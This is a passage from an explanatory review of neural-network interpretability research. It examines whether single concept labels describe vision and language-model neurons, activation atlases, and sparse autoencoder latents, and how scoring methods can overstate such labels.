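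Their results for the strongest responses count more heavily against single labels. On average, the region named by the single label covered only 14% of the neuron's mask, about half the share that dogs had in the invented example. Formulas raised this only to 15%, so both methods leave much of what activates these neurons undescribed.

La Rosa and colleagues also judged by hand whether the concepts in all five ranges were related. They found related concepts for about 15% of the neurons and counted the other 85% as polysemantic. Mu and Andreas, using only the strongest responses, counted 31% as polysemantic. La Rosa and colleagues caution that their judgements are subjective. The 85% may also be too high, since a neuron with one clear meaning could fail the test because of a generic colour label in its weakest range.

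A neuron's weaker responses account for much of its effect on the network's output. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each neuron of ResNet-50, a larger classifier, to zero and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 0.2% of images that excited a neuron most accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, the top 10% for 31%, and the top half for 77%. Strong responses have more effect per image than weak ones, but there are too few of them to account for most of the total.

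Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts, which predicts its response to any image $x$:

$$s(x) = w_1 P(c_1 \mid x) + w_2 P(c_2 \mid x) + \dots$$

Here $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is in the image, estimated by SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. The method fits the weights on a set of training images and adds another concept only if this improves the predictions enough, up to a limit of ten. One neuron in ResNet-50 received large weights for "snowmobile" and "ski". It also responds to dogs, but less strongly, so methods based only on the strongest responses identify its response to snow but not to dogs.

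On new images, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the neurons' real responses, using 4.7 concepts per neuron. Labels from Network Dissection reached 0.12. But the weighted sums also had a larger vocabulary and fitted the whole range of responses, while the single labels described only the strongest responses. In addition, the model that made the predictions was closely related to the one that chose the concepts. With a less closely related model, the scores fell to 0.30 and 0.10, so the similarity between the models accounts for only part of the gap. Measuring how much the extra concepts contribute would require comparing the weighted-sum method with a version limited to one concept per neuron.

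Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the neuron's real response with the predicted one and ran the rest of the network. On their scale, 0 means the prediction is no better than always using the neuron's average response, and 1 means the output is unaffected. Single labels scored 0.017 and weighted sums scored 0.073, so both kinds of description are poor by this standard.

| Study | Longer description | Measure | One label | Longer description's score |
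|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and Andreas | Formula of up to ten concepts | IoU | 0.059 | 0.099 |
| La Rosa and colleagues | Three-concept formula for each of five ranges | IoU | 0.05 | 0.15 (0.09 in the top range) |
| Oikarinen and Weng | Weighted sum of 4.7 concepts on average | Correlation with real responses | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Oikarinen and Weng | The same | Preserving the network's output | 0.017 | 0.073 |

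### Neurons that one label describes well

For some neurons, extra concepts add nothing useful. Oikarinen and Weng's method can stop after one concept, and it did so for a very monosemantic neuron in a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model. In two such transformers, descriptions averaged only 1.5 to 2 concepts, and the predictions for a few neurons correlated above 0.9 with their real responses. However, the method also stops early when no concept predicts the neuron well, so a short description does not always mean that a neuron is easy to interpret. Oikarinen and Weng think many neurons in these transformers are either very easy to interpret or hardly interpretable at all.

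Olah and colleagues make a broader case for single meanings. After thousands of hours of studying neurons, they believe that the typical neuron, or in some cases the typical direction combining several neurons, is understandable. Their most thorough example is a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves, each at a different angle. Images designed to excite these neurons contain curves, rotating a curve shifts the response from one neuron to the next, and later neurons use their outputs to detect circles and spirals. Olah and colleagues could also set the weights by hand to build curve detectors that behaved much like the originals. They concede that this evidence doesn't rule out that the neurons also respond to a second kind of input that is rare or excites them only weakly. Oikarinen and Weng's results give some reason to take that possibility seriously, since weak responses can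 add up to a large share of a neuron's effect.

One label can also fit a neuron that responds to inputs that look different. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways, then combines them in neurons that respond to both. "Dog head" describes these neurons accurately, whereas no comparable phrase covers both cat faces and car fronts.

### One picture for many image positions

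Even perfect labels for the neurons would not describe the vector at one image position. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) tried to give an overview of these vectors. They ran a million images through InceptionV1 and recorded the activation vector at one random position in each. They then used the UMAP algorithm to arrange the vectors on a plane so that similar ones were usually close together, drew a grid over the plane, and averaged the vectors in each cell. For each average, they adjusted an image until the activation it produced pointed in nearly the same direction. The result is an *activation atlas*, a map with one picture per cell. Each cell is also labelled with the image class that its vectors support most on average.

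A single picture in an atlas can show more than one feature. For example, sand and water appear in separate cells in a middle layer, but one picture combines them in a later layer. An atlas is therefore less restrictive than a one-word label for each position, but averaging still removes information about which features occur together.

Suppose all the vectors in a cell contain "fur" with weight 10. Half also contain "collar" with weight 4, and the other half contain "grass" with weight 4. If the three directions are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between the two kinds of vector is 100/116, or 0.86, so they could easily end up in the same cell. Their average has weights of 10 for fur, 2 for collar and 2 for grass. A cell in which every vector has exactly these weights would have the same average and the same picture, even though every position in it contains both collar and grass and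 no position in the first cell does.

Averaging obscures rare features even more. If only one vector in twenty contains the collar, its weight in the average is 0.2, and the picture will probably show only fur. Yet the collar accounts for 14% of the squared length of the vector that contains it. Carter and colleagues acknowledge both problems, writing that a badly chosen cell size can hide important features in the averages and that atlases "completely lose the original compositional structure" of activations. They also tried grouping the vectors with clustering algorithms such as k-means, but found the resulting pictures harder to interpret.

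The class labels in an atlas show that a secondary use can matter to the network. One group of cells in a middle layer shows windows. It supports the class "streetcar" most strongly but also contributes a lot to "fireboat", because fireboats have windows too. In a later layer, the vectors in one cell support "baseball" most but also support "great white shark", apparently because the red stitching on a ball resembles the shark's teeth and pink mouth. When Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball onto a picture of a grey whale, the network classified the picture as a great white shark. They tested ten patches of this kind on 1,000 images each and produced the intended error in about two images out of five. Someone reading only the top label of each cell would not have predicted these errors. Carter and colleagues found them by filtering the atlas for one class at a time, which brings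 out the cells' secondary uses.

In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) found images in which a single position both excites and inhibits a curve detector in InceptionV1, through different neurons of the previous layer. A description that kept only the strongest component at such a position could predict a strong response from the curve detector when the real response is weak. Hamblin and colleagues warn that interference between unrelated features in superposition could produce the same pattern, so the conflict need not involve two features relevant to curves.

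### Replacing neurons with learned directions

More recent work often still gives each unit one label but changes what counts as a unit. *PURE* (Dreyer, 2024) splits polysemantic vision neurons into purer features. Other researchers learn a new set of directions for a whole layer and label those. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024, revised March 2026) tested whether people find such directions easier to recognise than neurons. Each of the 481 participants saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine contrasting ones, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Some participants did this for neurons in the classifiers ResNet-50 and VGG16, and others for learned directions in the same networks. People recognised the common pattern more reliably for the learned directions, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

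This supports single labels for well-chosen units, but the participants judged only images that strongly activated a unit, so the study, like Network Dissection, didn't test weaker activations. Colin and colleagues also found the directions using non-negative matrix factorisation, which reconstructs each activation as a weighted sum of directions, so one activation can still contain several.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) examines individual image positions in a classifier that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92% accuracy. The last layer before pooling divides each image into a 7 × 7 grid, with a vector of 768 numbers at each position. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 latents on these vectors and inspected the 50 image patches that most strongly activated each of the leading latents. Sharma then tested eight latents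 further, chosen partly because they were easy to interpret. Three respond to a single structure, such as the struts between the wings of biplanes. Three others have what Sharma calls a "dominant pattern" along with weaker or occasional ones. For example, one responds mainly to the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s but also to the region around the engine.

Sharma concludes that the evidence for a class is often spread over several latents and positions. The coarse grid may explain some of the mixed responses, because a patch that covers one forty-ninth of the picture can easily contain both a wheel and part of an engine. A latent that responds to such a patch might still have a single meaning, but a finer grid would be needed to tell which part it responds to.

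## Language-model neurons described from their strongest activations

Researchers usually describe a neuron in a language model much as they describe one in a vision model. They run many texts through the model, pick out the ones that activate the neuron most strongly, and ask a person or another model what those texts have in common. They then test how well the answer predicts the neuron's responses to other texts. Under this method, a neuron's dominant feature is the concept shared by the texts that activate it most strongly.

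### A description for every neuron in GPT-2 XL

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to automate these steps for GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 MLP neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and found, for each neuron, the five excerpts with the highest response to any single token. They gave GPT-4 these excerpts, along with the neuron's response to every token, and asked for a short description. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's response to each token of other excerpts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses,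 which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they are unrelated.

Most descriptions scored poorly, with an average of 0.15 according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). OpenAI's summary of the work reports over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, while *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) counts about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. Scores were lower in later layers and much lower for larger models, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) note in *Automated Interpretability*.

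A low score could mean that a neuron doesn't represent a single concept, or that it does and GPT-4 missed it. To test whether the format of the excerpts lowered the scores, Lee and colleagues tried four simpler formats, such as plain text with brackets around the tokens that activated the neuron. With GPT-3.5 writing the descriptions, the simpler formats raised the average score for randomly chosen neurons from 0.10 to as much as 0.12. With GPT-4 writing them, the average was about 0.12 in every format. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, but theirs also scored low, so better writing alone would probably not produce high scores for most of these neurons.

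Describing directions in the space of neuron responses, instead of single neurons, helped much more. Bills and colleagues searched for directions that are easy to describe. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it and predict its responses, adjusted the direction to fit the predictions better, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Because the search aimed at a high score, the result is weak evidence about whether the model itself uses these directions. But it does show that short descriptions can fit some directions in a layer where they fit few of the neurons.

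### How the choice of test texts affects the score

Most neurons respond rarely, so a handful of random excerpts may contain no strong response to test a description against. Bills and colleagues therefore tested each description on five of the excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. They also tested descriptions on random excerpts alone, where scores were lower. The numbers above come from the mixed excerpts.

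*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) measures how much of a score can come from mixing the strongest excerpts with others. For 400 of the neurons, it replaces GPT-4's predictions with a rule that ignores the words and predicts 1 for every token in the five strongest excerpts and 0 for every other token. This rule scores 0.227 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions, and scores higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. Predicting each excerpt's true average response for all its tokens scores 0.288. GPT-4 was not told which excerpts were the strongest, so it did not use this shortcut. A description also deserves some credit for identifying the right kind of text, but the overall score does not separate this from picking out the right tokens within a text.

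Testing a description on a mixture of the strongest excerpts and random ones can also give it a high score when it covers very little of what a neuron does. Suppose that, in a million tokens of ordinary text, a neuron responds to chess terms at strength 10, to legal language at strength 4 and to dates at strength 2, and that these never coincide. Chess terms make up the top 0.1% of its responses. To test the description "chess", we predict 1 for every chess term and 0 for everything else. The mixed test uses ten excerpts of 64 tokens. Each of the five strongest contains four chess terms and nothing else that activates the neuron. Together, the five random excerpts contain six tokens of legal language and ten of dates.

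| Description | Share of tokens | Share of total response | Score on all tokens | Score on the mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.1% | 7% | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Legal language | 2% | 53% | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Dates | 3% | 40% | 0.45 | 0.11 |

The five strongest excerpts are all about chess, so GPT-4 would describe the neuron as responding to chess, and that description would easily pass the 0.8 mark, but chess accounts for only 7% of the neuron's total response. On ordinary text, "legal language" is a much better description, and even "dates" is slightly better than "chess". A test on random excerpts alone would correct this only with a large sample. Five random excerpts would probably contain no chess terms, so "chess" would predict no response anywhere and earn no credit.

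Showing GPT-4 more of the neuron's range does not fix the problem as long as descriptions are chosen by their scores on the mixed test. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* reports that Bills and colleagues got their best scores with only the five strongest excerpts, and that including tokens with weaker responses lowered the scores. In the invented case, a description that also mentioned legal language would be more accurate but would score hardly any higher on the mixed test.

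Descriptions can also be too broad and still score well. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" and has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong, but the test reveals this only if a random excerpt happens to contain "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is

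$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

so the description would nearly always get a perfect score. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) also warns that the mixed test favours overly broad descriptions, because it penalises predictions that are too low more than predictions that are too high. Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, make a similar point about random counterexamples, which they consider weak evidence that a description is precise.

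### An audit of the best-scoring descriptions

Huang and colleagues checked 300 of the descriptions that scored at least 0.8. For each, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the description, put them into sentences, and recorded whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large collection of texts for strings that excited the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fit the description.

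On average, a neuron responded to 64% of the strings that fit its description, and only 50% of the strings it responded to fit the description. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also to part of a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 neurons, descriptions that scored higher on Bills and colleagues' test did not tend to be more accurate (the correlation was −0.1), though all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that makes a correlation hard to detect.

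Even for the best-described 0.6% of neurons, then, the description left out about half of what activated them. This count weights every response above zero equally, however faint. Weighting responses by strength would probably make the descriptions look more complete, but they would still miss concepts like legal language in the invented neuron, where the weaker responses add up to most of the total.

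Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these neurons as the descriptions suggest. GPT-2 XL can complete prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, replacing its response with the one it gives to a different year should change the answer accordingly. They found little or no such effect. The descriptions may still be right about what excites the neurons, since changing one neuron may hardly affect a model that spreads a concept over many. The audit contains some evidence of such spreading. A simple classifier that used 16 neurons with similar descriptions predicted whether a string fit the description with an accuracy score of 0.73, but one that used 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69.

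Bills and colleagues also replaced neurons' responses with GPT-4's predictions and measured the effect on the output. On random texts, most descriptions scored very close to 0, so they preserved the output hardly better than a single constant number would. Oikarinen and Weng note that these results are much like their own for ResNet-50.

### One neuron, three apparent meanings

All of these tests take their texts from one collection. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the same unit can appear to have an entirely different meaning when the texts come from a different collection. They studied BERT, an older language model, and computed its final-layer vector at the marker token that begins each sentence. They call each of the vector's 768 coordinates a neuron, although these are coordinates of the layer's output and not MLP neurons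 like those in GPT-2 XL. Their 624,712 sentences came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

Among Quora questions, neuron 221 activated most strongly on those about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the question-answering dataset, it activated most strongly on sentences that began with a date and recounted an event, such as the Battle of Britain. In the novels, the sentences that activated it most described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher who looked at only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and missed the other two.

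Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most strongly activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. But random directions in the vector space did just as well as neurons, with a pattern in 82% of their sets. A clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron in BERT's final layer is therefore not evidence that the neuron has a meaning of its own. In AlexNet, by contrast, random rotations of the neurons had removed most of the matching concepts.

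Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar vectors to sentences on similar subjects, so these sentences form clusters. Whatever direction we choose, some cluster lies furthest along it, and sentences from that cluster fill the top ten. They share a subject because they are neighbours, whether or not the direction is related to it. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, and a linear classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from. The cluster furthest along a given direction is therefore likely to differ between collections.

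Suppose that along some direction, Quora questions about songs have activations near 5 and those about programming near 2, while Wikipedia sentences about historical events have activations near 5 and those about chemistry near 3. The ten sentences with the highest activations in each dataset would suggest that the direction means "songs" in Quora and "historical events" in Wikipedia. If the direction meant "songs", sentences about songs would have higher activations than similar sentences about other things in any dataset. A list of the top ten sentences cannot show whether this is true.

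To test this explanation, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances between a direction's top sentences with the distances from each of those sentences to its nearest neighbours in the full space. If the top sentences all come from one neighbourhood, the two sets of distances should be similar. On a scale from 0 to 1, their similarity averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one. The difference is statistically clear, but both numbers are so low that shared neighbourhoods are probably not the whole explanation. Some patterns may also depend mainly on who is looking for them. One person found patterns in 56% of the directions they examined, while another found more than one pattern per direction on average.

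Unusual sentences made the problem worse. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and a single question about a Dr. Dre lyric appeared in 56 of those lists. The illusion remained even after the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences in each collection into five groups, from those a neuron responded to most weakly to those it responded to most strongly, and checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within one collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, compared with almost none by chance. Because this test uses a neuron's whole range of responses, it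 can reveal a trend that doesn't show up in the ten sentences with the strongest responses.

### Five descriptions for each unit

PRISM, a three-step method from Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues' *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), still focuses on strong responses but allows several descriptions of each neuron.

Kopf and colleagues cut a large collection of web text into 512-token excerpts and rank them by the unit's average response. They sample 1,000 excerpts at even steps through the top 1%, which gives a wider selection than taking only the strongest few. They then use a separate language model to convert each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning, and group the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that places five centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. For each of the five clusters, they give Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 strongest excerpts, with brackets around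 the tokens that activated the unit most, and ask for a short description of what the excerpts have in common.

PRISM gave several descriptions of a neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning. The descriptions include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

If this sampling worked on single tokens, the top 1% for the invented neuron would contain all the chess terms and nearly half of the legal language, but no dates. PRISM would therefore find the legal language, which the five strongest excerpts miss, but would still leave out the dates, which account for 40% of the neuron's response.

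Another difficulty is that PRISM always uses five clusters, even if the unit responds to only one concept. K-means groups the excerpts by what they are about. A neuron that responds to "hours" and "minutes" would probably have excerpts about cooking, sport and travel, and PRISM could put each topic in a separate cluster. Kopf and colleagues show a neuron for which nearly all five descriptions mention units of time. One of the researchers labelled the same clusters without seeing Gemini's answers, and those labels also repeatedly referred to measurements of time. If a unit responds to more than five concepts, at least two of them must share a cluster.

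To detect this splitting, Kopf and colleagues measure how similar the five descriptions are in meaning. High similarity suggests a single concept, and low similarity suggests several. The result is a degree of similarity, not a count of the units for which one description is enough. They applied the measure to 60 units from each of four models: MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B, and sparse autoencoder latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2. The descriptions of Gemma's latents were the most alike at every depth. Those of Llama's neurons were often hardly more alike than descriptions picked at random from different neurons, so one description is least likely to be enough there. But poor descriptions of a neuron with no clear concept would also differ.

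### Whether five descriptions are better than one

Kopf and colleagues scored each description by having Gemini write ten texts that fit it and comparing the unit's average responses to these with its responses to 1,000 random texts. The measure, called AUC, is the probability that a text written to fit the description activates the unit more than a random text does, so guessing gives 0.5. For GPT-2 XL, they compared PRISM with descriptions from Bills and colleagues. For the other three models, they compared it with a method that also uses a unit's effects on the output.

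| Units | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | One description from another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

For GPT-2 XL, the improvement from 0.64 to 0.85 compares the best of PRISM's five descriptions per neuron with a single description from Bills and colleagues. In a control experiment, Kopf and colleagues gave each neuron five descriptions that belonged to other neurons. The best of the five still scored 0.65 on average, about the same as the descriptions from Bills and colleagues. Much of PRISM's advantage could therefore come from taking the best of five scores.

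The averages give a better idea of whether the extra descriptions identify anything. If the best of five scores 0.85 and all five average 0.65, the other four average

$$\frac{5 \times 0.65 - 0.85}{4} = 0.60$$

The same calculation gives 0.49 for the borrowed descriptions, which averaged 0.52. The remaining descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons therefore contain some information, which is evidence that many of these neurons respond to more than one thing, or at least to several versions of one thing. The other four descriptions average 0.47 for the Llama neurons, and 0.50 and 0.40 for the two sets of latents, so there is no sign of useful extra descriptions in these models.

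The low scores for latents may be partly due to the test. If a latent responds strongly to three tokens in a text of several hundred, its average response to the whole text barely rises, so even an accurate description could score poorly.

Weaker responses did not produce good descriptions either. When Kopf and colleagues sampled from the top quarter of excerpts in GPT-2 XL, the best description again scored 0.85. From the bottom quarter it scored 0.69, almost the same as the 0.68 they got from clusters of random sentences. La Rosa and colleagues found something similar in vision neurons, whose weakest responses mostly produced generic colour labels. But this test is biased against concepts that excite a neuron only weakly. If a neuron responds at 2 to dates and often responds at 4 to other things, texts full of dates may not stand out from random ones.

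A more recent method, *NeuronScope* (2026), also gives polysemantic neurons more than one description. On three open language models, its descriptions predicted neuron responses better than those from methods that write a single description in one pass. Like PRISM, it bases its descriptions on texts that strongly activate the neuron.

### Concepts assigned to ranges of response

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, used a neuron's whole range of responses, but they started from known concepts. They used texts that people had already sorted into classes, such as news stories about world affairs, sport, business, and science and technology. They found that a neuron's responses to each class follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, and that the curves for different classes often have different centres, especially in later layers. The neurons they studied are coordinates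 of a layer's output, as in the BERT study, and come from BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B.

They therefore assign a class $c$ to a range of responses and not to the whole neuron:

$$[\mu_c - 2.5\,\sigma_c,\; \mu_c + 2.5\,\sigma_c]$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the neuron's average response to texts in the class and $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation. If the curve is exactly normal, this range contains about 98.8% of the responses to that class.

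Haider and colleagues associate one neuron in Llama mainly with technology, but a researcher who read only the texts that activate it most strongly might call it a business neuron. Near the centre of its activation range for science and technology, the texts are about microprocessors and chips. Near the top, they mix technology with business, as in a story about subscription plans for Wi-Fi. Near the bottom, they mix it with sport and world affairs.

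To test whether the ranges affect the models' predictions, they tried to lower accuracy on one class without lowering it on the others. They chose the 30% of neurons in Llama's second-to-last layer (50% in GPT-2 and BERT) that respond most strongly to the class. In one condition, they set these neurons to zero on every input. In the other, they set a neuron to zero only when its response fell inside the range for that class. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost.

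| Model and texts | Target class, whole neurons | Target class, ranges | Other classes, whole neurons | Other classes, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87 | 85 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 81 | 78 | 15 | 2 |
| Llama, news | 93 | 94 | 66 | 48 |
| Llama, encyclopedia topics | 99 | 99 | 91 | 66 |

Using ranges did almost as much damage to the target class as setting whole neurons to zero, and less to the other classes. In BERT, neither method reduced accuracy on the other classes. Using ranges also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text. For the news classes, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.0 to 12.8 with whole neurons set to zero and to 8.0 with ranges.

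The two methods do similar damage to the target class almost by design. A range contains nearly all of a neuron's responses to its class, so both methods set nearly the same numbers to zero on those texts. The damage to the other classes is more informative because it depends on how often their responses fall inside the same range. This damage was small in GPT-2. In Llama, the other news classes still lost 48 points, so the ranges for different classes must overlap a great deal.

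Such overlap is possible even when the curves have clearly different centres. If two classes have the same standard deviation and their averages are two standard deviations apart, about 69% of the responses to one class fall inside the range assigned to the other. This drops to 7% when the averages are four standard deviations apart. A response inside one class's range is therefore weak evidence for that class unless the curves are far apart.

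In the invented neuron, the responses to chess, legal language and dates fall in separate ranges, so a response of 4 means legal language as long as no token has more than one of these features. If the neuron adds up its responses and a token is both a date and part of a legal phrase, the total is 6, which is in neither range. If a token has two features that each produce a response of 2, the total is 4, and the range method would misclassify the token as legal language.

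## Sparse autoencoders and the number of features active on one token

Describing a whole activation, rather than one neuron's response, requires a list of features and the weight of each one on a given token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a list from the activations. Here, the dominant feature of an activation is the latent, or learned feature, with the largest weight. The number of other active latents depends heavily on choices researchers make when they train the SAE, so counting them is not a reliable way to judge a single-feature description.

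### How an SAE takes an activation apart

An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes a weight for each latent, and the decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its weight and adds up the results. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an activation $a$ becomes a list of weights $z$ and then a reconstruction $\hat a$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b) + c), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

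Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ acts as a detector for one latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. There are usually many more latents than dimensions. In the run they studied most closely, Bricken and colleagues used 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. Training minimises

$$L = \|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, while the penalty on the weights pushes most of them to zero. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, and a larger value gives fewer active latents.

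The penalty also shrinks the weights that remain. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest weights, sets the others to zero and needs no penalty. L0 is then $k$ on every token, so a comma gets as many latents as a technical term. Gao and colleagues think this is probably not ideal. Two other common designs let the number vary from token to token, although the researcher still sets the average. BatchTopK keeps the largest weights across a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU keeps any weight above a learned threshold.

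### What is lost with fewer latents

L0 is typically in the dozens or low hundreds. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses 64 latents per token for the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, includes SAEs with average L0 values of 59 and 105 for early layers of Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions.

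Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the share of variance that an SAE with $n$ latents, $k$ of them active, fails to explain:

$$e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

For 16 million latents, the size of their largest SAE, it gives these values:

| Active latents per token | Variance explained, according to the formula |
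|---|---|
| 1 | 28% |
| 8 | 59% |
| 32 | 70% |
| 128 | 77% |

The figure for one latent is the least certain, because the formula may not work well with so few active latents. If it is roughly right, a single latent from a dictionary of 16 million explains less than a third of the variance. A larger dictionary would hardly help, because multiplying the number of latents by ten reduces the formula's first term by only 4% when one latent is active, compared with 31% when 32 are.

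In principle, an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly, since it could have a separate direction for each. Gao and colleagues call such an SAE "completely structure-less and uninteresting". It would resemble a clustering method such as k-means with a cluster for every activation, and we could not use its latents to learn which properties different activations share.

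Each row of the table describes a separately trained SAE, so 28% is not the contribution of the strongest latent among 32. Gao and colleagues also tested trained SAEs with only the strongest few latents kept on each token. The reconstruction continued to improve as they added latents in order of strength, up to the $k$ used in training, so the weaker latents also represent part of the activation.

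The reconstruction scores understate the effect on the output. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest SAE, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more common scale, which compares the increase in prediction error with the increase caused by setting the whole activation to zero. So even all the active latents together omit information that GPT-4 uses, and a description based on one of them would omit more.

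### The strongest latent's share

Papers on SAEs often show a few latents that are active on a token, but rarely all of them with their weights. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, suggest that the activation at the word "Canada" might contain features for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". This example is an illustration and gives no weights, so each feature's share can't be calculated. No study seems to have reported how the strongest latent's share of an activation varies from token to token.

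If 64 latents are active on a token, the strongest must have at least 1/64, or 1.6%, of the total weight. If the weights were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the strongest would have about 3%. Real weights are probably less even, which would make the strongest latent's share larger.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured something close to this. They define a latent's share of an activation as

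$$\rho_i = \frac{|z_i|}{\sum_j |z_j|}$$

and average it over many inputs. They evaluated more than 600 SAEs, and in the median one, the ten latents that fire most often accounted for 7.8% of the total weight. In some SAEs they accounted for over 30%. These are the same ten latents for every token, whereas the strongest latent changes from token to token, so its share could be higher or lower than these figures.

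Zhang and Wang also found that these shares tend to rise as L0 falls. In SAEs for GPT-2 Small, they rose in 17 of 18 combinations of size and design. Some of the increase is arithmetic. If 64 latents have equal weights, each has 1.6% of the total, and if only 16 are allowed, each has 6.3%. A latent can therefore look more dominant because the researcher chose a smaller L0, even though the language model is the same.

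The share also depends on which directions the SAE has learned. Suppose "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" are perpendicular features, and both have strength 1 when the token is "short". An SAE with one latent for each feature gives both a weight of 1, so each has half the total. An SAE with a latent that points halfway between the two directions could reconstruct the same activation perfectly with that latent alone, at weight $\sqrt{2}$. L0 would then be 1 instead of 2, and the strongest latent's share would be 100% instead of 50%, although the activation still contains both features.

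### When one latent contains several features

Training favours the second SAE in this example because its total weight is 1.41 instead of 2, which lowers its penalty. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call the result *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption* (2024). It arises when one feature occurs only with another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The latent for the specific feature absorbs the direction of the general one, and the general latent stops firing when the specific feature is present.

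In a Gemma Scope SAE with an average L0 of 59, one latent fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a probe uses to detect an initial S, about a fifth of the first latent's similarity. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the probe's direction to the activation as the first latent does.

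To check that the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues prompted it for the first letter of "short" and deleted latents one at a time. Deleting the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than deleting any other. But if they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent beforehand, deleting what remained of it had no significant effect. The label "short" describes when the latent fires, but a reader could easily miss that the latent also supplies the first letter. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

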